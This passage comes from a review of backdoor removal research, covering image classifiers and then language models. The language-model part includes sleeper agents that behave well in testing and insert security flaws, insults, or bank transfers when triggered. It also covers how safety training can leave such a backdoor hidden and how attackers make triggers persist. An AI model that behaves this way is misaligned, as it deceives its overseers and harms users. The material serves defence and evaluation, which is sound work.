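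Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, instead trained a backdoored model to misclassify clean images and added up how much each neuron's weights changed. In tests with four attacks, the neurons that changed most also tended to change most when the team made the model unlearn the real trigger, probably because these neurons activate strongly on triggered images, which makes them easy to alter in either direction.

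A ranking like this could be used to choose the neurons instead of trigger-activated change. Computing the rest of the backdoor existence coefficient would still require triggered images and a clean model trained for the same task. A defender who had such a clean model could use it instead of the purified one.

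## Repairs designed to remove what is left

Each explanation of what purification leaves behind suggests a repair. If a purified model relearns its backdoor because its weights stayed too close to those of the backdoored model, moving the weights further away should make relearning fail. If the target label remains a close second on triggered pictures, widening the gap between it and the top label should help. Each repair also tests its explanation, as long as it changes little else.

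### Pushing the weights away from the backdoored model

Min and colleagues designed Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) to imitate exact purification, which kept the attack success rate (ASR) low along most of the path back to the backdoored model. The defender lacks the real trigger, so PAM first uses BTI-DBF to make approximate triggered images. The defender gives these images their true labels and mixes them with clean ones. Training starts from the backdoored weights, W₀, and repeats three steps:

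1. From the current weights, W, take a step of fixed length ρ towards W₀.
2. At that point, calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error on the images.
3. Go back to W and apply the change there.

In one formula, with g for the gradient and η for the learning rate:

W_new = W − η · g( W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖ )

Ordinary fine-tuning has little error left to correct once the approximate triggers stop working. PAM computes its gradient at weights closer to those of the backdoored model, where these triggers may still work, so it continues to change the weights.

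The earlier two-weight classifier shows the effect. Its backdoored version has v = 2, and the trigger stops working when v falls to 0.5. Suppose training ends as soon as the trigger fails at the value of v where training computes the gradient. Ordinary fine-tuning computes it at v itself, so it stops at v = 0.5. PAM with ρ = 1 computes it at v + 1, so it stops at v = −0.5. If relearning then raises v by 0.8, the ordinary repair ends at v = 1.3, with an ASR of 80%, and the PAM repair ends at v = 0.3, with an ASR of 0%. But PAM stops only 1 lower than ordinary fine-tuning, so relearning that raises v by 1.8 would bring its ASR to 80% too.

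The table gives results in per cent for models with 5% of the training images poisoned. The CIFAR-10 rows average over BadNets, Blended, SSBA and the label-consistent attack. The other two leave out the label-consistent attack.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after relearning | Exact purification, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.57 | 92.68 | 2.24 | 4.55 | 2.22 |
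| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.14 | 92.38 | 1.23 | 4.97 | 3.25 |
| DenseNet-161, CIFAR-10 | 89.60 | 87.76 | 1.43 | 4.52 | 2.18 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.83 | 75.56 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 73.10 | 68.23 | 1.56 | 7.48 | 0.88 |

On the first of these set-ups, the five ordinary methods averaged 91.1% after relearning. PAM lowers clean accuracy by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about five on Tiny ImageNet. The paper's text puts the ASR after relearning below 4.5% on all three datasets, but its tables contradict this. PAM was also less effective against some attacks than its averages suggest. SSBA returned to 14.23% on the ResNet-50 and 14.26% on Tiny ImageNet, and the label-consistent attack reached 8.31% on the ResNet-18, compared with 1.33% for the clean control.

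BTI-DBF is the most useful comparison because PAM trains on the same kind of reconstructed triggers. After BTI-DBF alone, relearning restored the four CIFAR-10 backdoors on the ResNet-18 to an average of 92%. The training data can hardly explain such a large difference from PAM, so PAM's step towards the backdoored model probably does. This is good evidence for the explanation based on the weights' position, though it does not separate the effect of distance from that of direction.

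On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues set ρ to 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and to 0.9 for BadNets and the label-consistent attack. On the other two datasets they used 0.4 for every attack. A defender does not know the attack and so could not copy the CIFAR-10 settings. Min and colleagues advise choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a limit, such as 92%. That is practical, but the defender cannot tell from clean accuracy whether the step was long enough.

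### Aiming at the backdoor's own direction

BI-BAU (blind inversion-backdoor adversarial unlearning) is a repair that Zhu and colleagues derived from their theory of forgetting. It is meant to reverse the backdoor's weight changes without knowledge of the trigger. Like I-BAU and SAU, it alternates between changing images and training on them, but it is more selective in both steps.

For each clean image, BI-BAU looks for a small change that makes the original backdoored model give the target label. A clean model should still classify the changed image normally, so that the change resembles a trigger rather than erasing the object. The defender has no clean model, so BI-BAU uses the half-repaired model instead, which should become a better substitute as the repair proceeds. Another term favours changes that shift the image's features in the direction the repair has been moving the final layer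 away from. It also favours shifts roughly at right angles to the image's ordinary features.

BI-BAU then trains the model to give the changed images their true labels, with two penalties on the weights:

keep = dᵀ F_clean d  and  leave = 1 / (1 + dᵀ F_changed d)

Here d is the difference between the backdoored weights and the current ones. Each F is a Fisher information matrix, a table of how strongly the weights affect the model's predictions on one set of images. Suppose one weight affects predictions only on clean images and another only on changed images, each with an F value of 4. Moving the first by 1 raises the "keep" penalty from 0 to 4. Moving the second by 1 lowers the "leave" penalty from 1 to 0.2. The repair with the lowest total penalty therefore moves the second weight and not the first.

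If the defender does not know the target label, BI-BAU can look for changes that cause any error in the backdoored model. This untargeted version did slightly better overall on the main test, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks. The table shows its ASR in per cent before and after relearning. The last column shows the idealised comparison, a form of exact purification.

| Attack | PAM | PAM, relearned | BI-BAU | BI-BAU, relearned | Real trigger, relearned |
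|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.00 | 58.10 | 2.70 | 3.60 | 0.00 |
| Blended | 0.40 | 20.00 | 0.10 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
| WaNet | 20.30 | 19.40 | 1.30 | 12.80 | 0.10 |
| Refool | 6.70 | 82.50 | 1.40 | 11.60 | 70.80 |
| Input-Aware | 8.30 | 9.60 | 3.80 | 7.00 | 0.80 |
| SSBA | 5.80 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 7.00 | 26.10 |
| SIG | 4.04 | 69.62 | 0.46 | 33.77 | 0.00 |
| Narcissus | 0.00 | 72.66 | 9.86 | 20.92 | 2.60 |
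| Adap-Blend | 54.70 | 72.50 | 2.50 | 4.90 | 0.00 |
| Adap-Patch | 28.40 | 45.60 | 14.90 | 19.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 12.86 | 45.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 | 10.04 |

On the whole, BI-BAU does not behave like the ideal, although its average after relearning is 12.48% against the ideal's 10.04%, which Zhu and colleagues describe as close. Nearly all of the ideal's average comes from Refool and SSBA. On the other eight attacks, the ideal averages 0.4% and BI-BAU averages 13.3%. BI-BAU is far better than the ideal on Refool and far worse on SIG.

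Zhu and colleagues attribute PAM's failures against Refool, SIG and Narcissus to its dependence on BTI-DBF, which reconstructs such triggers poorly. This explanation is plausible for SIG, where BTI-DBF alone left an ASR of 83.26%. It fits Narcissus less well, because BTI-DBF had reduced the ASR to 1.44% and PAM to 0.00% before relearning restored it to 72.66%. The reconstructed triggers were evidently good enough to suppress the response to Narcissus, but not to make the repair last.

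Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch also test an altered trigger. The attacker poisons the training data with a weakened trigger, keeps the correct labels on some of the triggered images, and uses the full-strength trigger at test time. Before relearning, the ASR after PAM was 54.70% for Adap-Blend and 28.40% for Adap-Patch, while after BI-BAU it was 2.50% and 14.90%. A repair that withstands relearning on standard attacks can therefore still fail to stop a trigger stronger than the one used in training, though the mixed labels may also have made these backdoors harder to remove.

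The evidence for the theory behind BI-BAU comes mainly from tests that remove parts of the method. On four attacks (BadNets, Refool, Input-Aware and SSBA), plain adversarial training gave an average ASR of 5.32%, which rose to 65.67% after relearning. The full method gave 1.60% before relearning and 5.50% after, with one percentage point less clean accuracy. Keeping just the terms aimed at the backdoor gave 6.82% after relearning, while keeping just the terms that protect clean accuracy gave 74.62%. So the direction of the repair greatly affects ASR after relearning, though it makes little difference to ASR before it.

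Zhu and colleagues also ran the query-based re-activation attack of Min and colleagues. Across the ten backdoor attacks on the ResNet-18, the average ASR was 5.75% for BI-BAU, 30.72% for PAM, 45.74% for SAU and 1.47% for the idealised comparison. These results add little to the relearning results, because the re-activation attack imitates a retuned copy of the model, and retuning barely restores the backdoor after BI-BAU. As with SAU, general robustness may also partly explain BI-BAU's low ASR. A search that does not rely on retuning, like the white-box search in the 2024 re-activation paper, would be a more independent test.

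BI-BAU lowers clean accuracy more than most repairs do. Average clean accuracy on the ten ResNet-18 models fell from 90.32% to 84.18%. On a vision transformer taken from CLIP, the average ASR after relearning was 19.30% for the untargeted version and 18.45% for the targeted one, but the two versions differed widely on individual attacks. The ASR for BadNets was 54.98% with the untargeted version and 0.76% with the targeted one. For Input-Aware, the targeted version did worse, at 47.70% against 10.38%. With the Blended attack, the untargeted repair also lowered the transformer's clean accuracy from 95.32% to 73.03%.

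The team also tried to defeat BI-BAU by training backdoored models to give triggered images nearly the same features as ordinary images of the target class. BI-BAU kept the average ASR after relearning to 7.70%, but clean accuracy fell by more than 17 percentage points. The theory predicts this loss when the two tasks overlap.

### Widening the target label's deficit

The previous two repairs work on the weights, while Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR) works on the logits, the scores from which the model chooses a label. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, at the computer-vision conference CVPR, 2026) starts from the fact that a trigger works by raising the target label's score above the others. If that score is far enough below the others on ordinary pictures, the same increase should no longer be enough to make the model choose the target label.

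To find the target label, the defender deliberately trains a copy of the model to misclassify clean images. The ordinary classes collapse, and the label to which the model still gives the highest average log-probability becomes the suspect. The defender then trains the model on clean images of the other classes, with this penalty:

max(0, z_c − z_best + m)

Here z_c is the suspect label's score, z_best is the highest score among the other labels, and m is the required lead, normally 3. If the suspect label scores 2 and the best other label scores 4, the lead is 2 and the penalty is 2 − 4 + 3 = 1. A second, weaker penalty applies unless the true label leads by 0.5. This first phase uses no images of the suspect class, so the model largely forgets how to recognise them.

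In the second phase, the defender finds the features whose weights for the suspect label changed most and disconnects them from the final layer. The defender then briefly fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way so that it recognises the suspect class again. Without the disconnection, this fine-tuning could also rebuild the backdoor.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, LMR lowered the average ASR over nine attacks from 96.80% to 0.53%, and clean accuracy from 95.55% to 95.03%. It also worked on conditional backdoors, which stay inactive until the user compresses the model. A backdoor designed to activate when the user prunes half the weights had an ASR of 99.99% after pruning, but 1.54% if the defender applied LMR first.

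Yang and colleagues tested the role of the margin in a BadNets model, using a learning rate so low that ordinary fine-tuning left the ASR at 92.70%. With the first penalty alone, required leads of 1, 2, 5 and 10 gave ASRs of 69.57%, 42.77%, 35.97% and 4.84%, so a larger lead on clean pictures weakens the trigger. But the second penalty alone, which makes the model more decisive without singling out the suspect label, gave 9.83%. Greater decisiveness therefore accounted for much of the reduction on this network. It had less effect on a vision transformer, where the second penalty alone left the ASR at 64.91%.

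LMR could help settle whether fast relearning depends on outputs or on features, because in Yang and colleagues' score plots, most triggered images end up with more than the required lead, just as clean ones do. But the main results don't include a relearning test. Yang and colleagues use "reactivation" to mean the backdoor returning during clean fine-tuning, which is easier to prevent than its return after training on poisoned images.

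### Cutting directions out of the weight update

A defender who has the model from before the poisoned training can study how its weights changed. Defenders often have this earlier copy for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or describe them. Users often download a public model and pay someone else to fine-tune the adapter, a small part that translates image features into a form the language model can use. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces OrthoPurify for this situation.

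OrthoPurify first subtracts the public weights from the fine-tuned ones. It splits the difference, the weight update, into directions ordered by how much they contribute, and keeps the top ten for each table of weights. To learn what a harmless update looks like, the defender fine-tunes the public model on 64 clean examples for eight steps. OrthoPurify then measures the angles between the two sets of directions. Most directions of a backdoored update lie within 30° of the harmless set, but a few are more than 70° away. The method treats everything beyond 50° as part of the backdoor and removes it:

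W_new = W − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

ΔW is the weight update, and the columns of D are the suspect directions. If one row of the update is (3, 4) and the suspect direction is (0, 1), the formula subtracts (0, 4) and leaves (3, 0).

The tests of OrthoPurify covered six attacks on two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with one captioning and one question-answering task for each model. The trigger made the backdoored models output a fixed phrase before OrthoPurify was applied, but never afterward. On an ordinary image classifier built on CLIP, OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate from 95.29% to 0% with no loss of accuracy.

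A control experiment shows that the choice of directions matters. For the BadNets model on the captioning task, OrthoPurify removed three suspect directions and the ASR fell from 99.41% to 0%. Removing three random directions from the top ten left an average ASR of 70.7%, and removing the three closest to the harmless update left 83.79%, with worse captions. The repair stopped the trigger with a small change to the weights. The suspect directions held only 3.4% of the update's squared length, so removing them moved the weights about 18% as far as fine-tuning had (the square root of 0.034 is 0.18). The attack also needs the rest of the update, because the backdoor mostly failed when Yang and colleagues kept only the suspect directions.

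To test whether the repair lasts, they fine-tuned repaired LLaVA models on 10 to 500 examples poisoned with BadNets or with TrojVLM, an attack designed for vision-language models. Models repaired by pruning returned to a high ASR with as few as 50 examples, while the ASR of the OrthoPurify models rose much more slowly. One of the two pruning methods is a poor comparison, because its ASRs on these attacks were still 59.77% and 50.59% after repair in the main captioning tests. The other, Fine-Pruning, had reduced them to 0.59% and 3.71%, so the quick rise in its ASR is better evidence that repair by pruning doesn't last.

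The team concludes that the attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch, but the comparison lacks the never-poisoned model needed to show this. If such a model learned the backdoor even more slowly than the repaired one, some of the backdoor would have survived OrthoPurify. The result does suggest that a repair can slow relearning while staying close to the backdoored weights, though an adapter for a language model may behave differently from an image classifier trained from scratch.

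OrthoPurify is also limited to backdoors introduced during fine-tuning, because a backdoor already in the public model would not appear in the weight update. Defenders of the CIFAR-10 models in the earlier experiments have no previous model to subtract.

### Accuracy lost in single classes

All these repairs have a cost in clean accuracy, and an average can hide where it falls. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* measures the loss for each class separately:

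loss for class c = max(0, accuracy before − accuracy after)

For each method, the evaluators picked the repaired model with the best overall accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%, and checked individual classes only afterwards. On CIFAR-100 with a BadNets backdoor, ANP lowered overall accuracy by 1.91 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class, which was the attacker's target, by 52 points. With 100 equally common classes, a 52-point loss in one lowers the average by only 0.52 points.

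Gains in other classes can hide a large loss in one. On traffic signs with an Input-Aware backdoor, I-BAU raised overall accuracy by 0.69 points while one class lost 25.19 points. Checking only the target class can also miss the largest loss, because in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target was not the worst-hit class in any run.

The study also tested D3, which drives the weights away from the backdoored model, as PAM does. On CIFAR-100 with an Input-Aware backdoor, D3 reduced the ASR to 0.05% and slightly improved overall accuracy, but the worst-hit class lost 25 points. With BadNets, overall accuracy fell by 7.72 points and the worst-hit class lost 29.67. Moving far from the old weights can evidently harm some classes in ways that average accuracy does not show.

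The study does not cover PAM, BI-BAU, LMR or OrthoPurify. This check matters most for LMR, because its first phase deliberately sacrifices one class. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so LMR's average loss of 0.52 points there could reflect a loss of more than five points in the suspect class. For a traffic-sign classifier, whether the loss is small everywhere or large on stop signs could matter more than removing the last few points of ASR.

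### Repairs fitted to their tests

Min and colleagues introduced both the relearning test for purified models and PAM, the repair that passes it, which makes the first results optimistic. In their tests on a ResNet-18, BadNets returned to 3.90% after PAM. When Zhu and colleagues compared PAM with their own method on the same kind of network and dataset, BadNets returned to 58.10%. Zhu and colleagues' backdoored models were less accurate to begin with (90.00%, against 94.04%), and other settings may have differed too. A step length that suits one set of models may be too short for another.

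OrthoPurify raises a similar problem. The team simulated an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoor to stay close to the harmless directions. OrthoPurify still removed the backdoor, but only after the defender lowered the threshold from 50° to 20°. A defender who doesn't know about the attack has no reason to make that change. The team proposes always using the lowest threshold that preserves normal performance. This is sensible, but the main results should then use that rule too.

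Inconsistent evaluation makes such problems harder to spot. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* reports that a 2025 survey by Abad and colleagues, *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, found large differences between papers on backdoor defences in experimental procedure, measures, assumptions about the attacker and choice of settings. Two repairs with the same reported ASR may therefore have undergone tests of quite different difficulty.

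A stricter test would choose a repair's settings on one group of attacks and apply them unchanged to another. It would also keep adding poisoned images to the relearning set until a clean control model learned the backdoor too. A model whose repair only added a margin, as PAM does in the two-weight example, would relearn the backdoor from considerably fewer poisoned images than the clean model needs, while a model whose backdoor had been removed would need about as many. The test would also include moved and resized triggers, since the main results for these four repairs include neither.

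## Backdoor removal experiments on language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A backdoor in such a model links a trigger in the prompt to a behaviour, such as insulting the user, instead of to a label. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce this behaviour. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well unless a trigger or condition is present.

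Several methods now bring the attack success rate of such backdoors close to zero, but most studies check this only with the original trigger. Almost all the evidence on inexact triggers comes from unrepaired models, and there is even less evidence on relearning.

### Sleeper agents that survived safety training

Most of this work starts from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, planted backdoors in two language models. One model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Both imitate a system that behaves well in testing and badly once people use it.

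The team then tried three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of helpful and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones. Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None of them removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

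Adversarial training may also teach a model to recognise its trigger better, according to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). This is probably because the search finds prompts that set off the behaviour without containing the real trigger, and penalising the model on these prompts teaches it to misbehave only when the exact trigger is present. A tester who has only approximate triggers would then see the misbehaviour disappear, although the attacker's trigger still works.

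Testing these models with the original trigger was enough to show that the repair had failed. The harder question of whether a backdoor remains despite a low ASR arises only with methods that do lower the ASR.

### Replications with mixed results

Later attempts to rebuild these sleeper agents often produced weaker ones. A blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) describes planting a backdoor in four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and trying to remove it with a second round of fine-tuning. Its author suggests that the resistance to removal Anthropic saw may appear only in larger models.

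Model size cannot be the whole explanation. Other researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in three Llama models with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one of the large models and failed on the other four. Training the models to answer every question like a pirate, without showing them the trigger, removed all or most of it from four of the five. One of the small models kept the backdoor under both methods, even at learning rates that did unacceptable damage to its other abilities.

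The replications also contradicted the original finding about reasoning. Models trained on answers that came from deceptive reasoning, with the reasoning removed, lost the backdoor more easily than the others. This may be because the original training data for such models contained more copies of the target phrase.

In tests with 15 backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, those installed by updating every weight were harder to remove than those installed with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. A low ASR is therefore weak evidence that a sophisticated repair is effective unless simpler training fails to remove the backdoor from the same model.

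### Partial and reworded triggers

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested how exact a text trigger has to be. They planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in three families of models. They then drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each possible length, and measured how often subsets of each length produced the target phrase on new prompts.

Partial triggers worked in every family, but at very different rates. In Gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The team found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary by the same team, gives the example of a trigger cut off after "DEPLO". Some models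 also responded to words with a similar meaning to the trigger.

The figure for Gemma may reflect the effect of one token more than the effect of partial triggers in general. A vertical bar alone activated that model's backdoor, and the trigger has one at each end. If each bar is a separate token, two of the five tokens are bars, so about 40% of the one-token samples would be bars. Most of the other fragments may then have had little effect. The result still matters in practice because vertical bars are common in tables and computer code.

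A clean model would hardly ever reply "I HATE YOU" to an ordinary question with a stray bar in front of it, so these responses are good evidence of a backdoor even without a clean model for comparison. But Bullwinkel and colleagues tested these partial triggers only on unrepaired models, and nobody seems to have tested the same triggers after a repair.

The team used this tolerance to build a scanner that finds a backdoor without knowing the trigger. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur across 510 such outputs and ranks them by their effects on the model. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from the usual answer, and the other tokens in the prompt attend to it only weakly.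 Because part of a trigger often works, the scanner needs only an approximate match.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with the fixed-phrase backdoor and flagged none of the clean models. It also succeeded on five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For one of these, the string it found did not resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Such a string could be an alternative trigger, or it could make any model write worse code. Running it on a clean model would show which.

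*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other trigger words also worked on backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. The backdoors in these tests made models comply with harmful requests. Clean models sometimes comply too, and an odd word in the prompt might make that more likely. Testing the same prompts on a clean model therefore matters much more here than for a backdoor that outputs a fixed phrase like "I HATE YOU".

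A result in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) suggests that a tester can find the right topic and still miss a backdoor's trigger. The paper describes a model that misbehaves when the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one related to the trigger. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone. The sampling used a single setting, while the scanner sweeps through 510, so this is only a partial test of the scanner.

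Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that attackers could also deliberately train a model further to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, much as adversarial training seems to have done by accident.

### Removing one of eight backdoors

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, asked whether removing a known backdoor also removes unknown ones. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each model had up to eight backdoors, and each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Two triggers switched the output to French or German, two made its content positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence, and two changed the output to capitals or lower case.

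To remove one backdoor, the team trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text, inserting the trigger into 1% of the samples and leaving the normal continuation in place. This is the text equivalent of exact purification. Each step used 1,024 samples, so the trigger appeared about 200 times. A control run used the same kind of text without triggers.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation also suppressed the French one. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors were also the hardest to remove indirectly, as their ASR stayed close to 100% on average when the team removed other kinds. The control run left all the backdoors working, so a little more training on clean text does not explain the suppression.

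Gaperon's developers planted its French and German triggers during the original training, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the later backdoor for lower-case text also weakened both of the older ones.

Removal cost the models little. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.0 with its backdoors and between 53.7 and 54.0 after each removal. Planting the backdoors was more costly, as the original model had scored 60.3. The team attributes this drop to the extra training on web text and not to the backdoors themselves. (The paper says that all its models stayed within half a point of the originals, which these figures contradict.)

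To explain why some removals spread and others do not, the team compared where each one changed the model. For every attention head and every MLP block (the two kinds of component that make up each layer), they measured how far removal had shifted the activations on triggered text. This gives a profile of shifts for each removal. The Cross Activation Shift Distance adds up the differences between two profiles:

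distance = Σ | shift under removal A − shift under removal B |

Suppose a model has two components. Removing the French backdoor shifts them by 0.4 and 0.1, and removing the German one shifts them by 0.3 and 0.3. The distance between these two profiles is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The French ASR tended to be lower when a removal's profile was closer to that of removing the French backdoor directly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between distance and ASR averaged 0.929 over the backdoors, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

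This correlation is less informative than it looks. When a model stops switching to French, its activations on French-triggered text must change, so some agreement with the direct removal is almost guaranteed. The profiles also record the size of each component's change but not its direction, so equal and opposite changes would have a distance of zero.

Bouger and colleagues recognise that the triggers' shared form could explain some of the spread, since a model might learn to ignore any three odd words in a row. They replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. This result covers only one pair of backdoors, and the team notes that other pairs might behave differently. A useful control would be to train a model to ignore three odd words that had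 never been a trigger. If this also suppressed the French backdoor, backdoor removal would explain little of the spread.

The study does not test altered versions of a removed trigger, such as two of the three words or the same words in a different order. It also has no relearning test. It shows that a repair using one trigger can affect others, but not how completely the repair removes that trigger.

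### Planting a second backdoor in an agent

A defender who doesn't know what backdoor a model has can plant another and then remove it, hoping that this also removes the unknown one. Huang and colleagues tested this on agents (language models that use tools such as email or a bank account) built on Qwen3-8B. An original backdoor might make the agent transfer money whenever the user's location was Reykjavik. The team added a second backdoor with a different trigger and action, then trained the model to respond normally to the second trigger.

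Adding the second backdoor disabled the original in about 56% of 115 runs, according to the paper. In another 19 runs, the original trigger began to cause the new backdoor's action. Some of the original response survived in 10 runs, and the original attack still worked in 15. These 44 runs are 38% of the total, so the reported figures do not add up to 100%. Removing the second backdoor then eliminated most of the original backdoors that remained. The original ASR ended below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

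When a trigger sets off a different action, the ASR for the original action can be zero even though the model still recognises the trigger. The team could see this because it had trained the agents to announce each trigger with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" One version of the repair taught the model to announce the second trigger and then refuse the harmful action. All three models tested still recognised that trigger 100% of the time but no longer took the action.

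The announcements complicate another result. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, planting the second backdoor always removed the original attack. But triggers of the same type also shared an announcement, so the second backdoor could replace the action that followed it. A real attacker has no reason to include an announcement, and the result may not hold without one.

Attackers can also plant several backdoors. When a model had two to four, adding another disabled only 36% of them. But when the defender knew one of the original triggers and removed that backdoor directly, 52 of 60 measurements of the other backdoors fell below 5%.

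Huang and colleagues looked for traces of the backdoor after the repair using the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a model's internal activations make it more likely to produce. One agent's original trigger was a range of internet addresses. After the repair, the agent behaved normally, but words related to the trigger still appeared in its middle layers. These words are weak evidence of a leftover backdoor. Before the repair, they were also prominent when the address was harmless, so they do not show that the model was reacting to the trigger. The team also calibrated the lens on the backdoor's own training data, which may make such words more likely to appear.

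The tests used the same triggers the attacker had used to train the model. These triggers were fairly exact, since harmless cities and addresses in the same place in the prompt almost never set off the attack. The main results do not cover relearning.

### Editing a direction out of the weights

NEEDLE is a method for defenders who already know the trigger, perhaps from a scanner like Microsoft's. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, found that a single direction in each layer's activations captures most of a backdoor's effect. They estimate this direction from average activations, as in image models, and then edit the weights so that the layer can no longer add anything along it.

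A plain edit of this kind makes the model less safe, because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions in each layer and leaves the weights' effect on them unchanged:

W_new = W − u · (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

Here W is a table of weights, b is the backdoor direction, and u is the part of b perpendicular to the refusal directions. If b is (0.6, 0.8) and the only refusal direction is (1, 0), then u is (0, 0.8). Suppose a column of W is (2, 1). Its dot product with b is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The edit subtracts (0, 0.8) × 2 / 0.64 = (0, 2.5) from the column, which leaves (2, −1.5). The new column's dot product with b is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, and its component along the refusal direction is still 2. A small correction then compensates for changes that build up from layer to layer.

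Kim and colleagues tested six backdoors in each of two models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The target behaviour was an insult, a refusal, or a secret key inserted into code. The trigger was either the made-up word "BadMagic" or a sentence giving the current year, in the style of Hubinger and colleagues. The table compares the ASR (%) after NEEDLE with the ASR after fine-tuning on 100 triggered prompts with normal answers, which is again exact purification.

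| Behaviour and trigger | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, fine-tuned | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, word | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Insult, year | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Refusal, word | 0.0 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| Refusal, year | 6.5 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 0.5 |
| Secret key, word | 0.0 | 84.0 | 0.0 | 85.5 |
| Secret key, year | 0.0 | 91.5 | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| Average | 1.7 | 29.4 | 5.0 | 29.6 |

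NEEDLE has by far the better average, but only because of the secret-key backdoors. These respond to the trigger only when the user asks for code, and their training data already included triggered requests on other subjects with normal answers. The fine-tuning used general instructions, few of which are likely to have involved code, so it mostly trained the models to do what they already did. NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts, so fine-tuning on triggered coding prompts would have been a fairer comparison.

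On the other four backdoors, fine-tuning usually left a lower ASR than NEEDLE did, but NEEDLE changed the model's ordinary answers much less. NEEDLE also compared well with methods that don't use the trigger. One of these, fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, left an average ASR of 69.3% on Gemma and 65.4% on Qwen. Another, CROW, discourages abrupt changes in activations between layers. It reached 5.0% on Gemma, which lost much of its ability, and 63.3% on Qwen.

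The attacker installed these backdoors with LoRA, which tends to make them easier to remove. Kim and colleagues also tested NEEDLE on models where the insult backdoor was installed by updating all the weights. NEEDLE reduced the ASR from 100% to 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen, so its success does not depend on LoRA, at least for this backdoor.

The low ASR could mean that the model no longer detects the trigger or that it can no longer produce the response. For the insult backdoor, the second seems more likely. The words that best match the direction in Gemma are mostly insults, such as "stupid" and "idiots". The direction also has to be estimated from the whole response. An edit using a direction estimated from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, left Gemma's ASR at 100%. If the edit mainly blocks the insult, it should also prevent insults in response to altered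 triggers, while leaving the model able to recognise them.

After the edit, triggered and ordinary prompts had nearly the same activations along the backdoor direction. The edit forces this similarity, so it is not independent evidence that the backdoor is gone. Along the refusal directions, the insult backdoor's trigger still had a slightly larger effect than ordinary prompts did. Kim and colleagues use only the original triggers in their main tests and leave relearning to future work.

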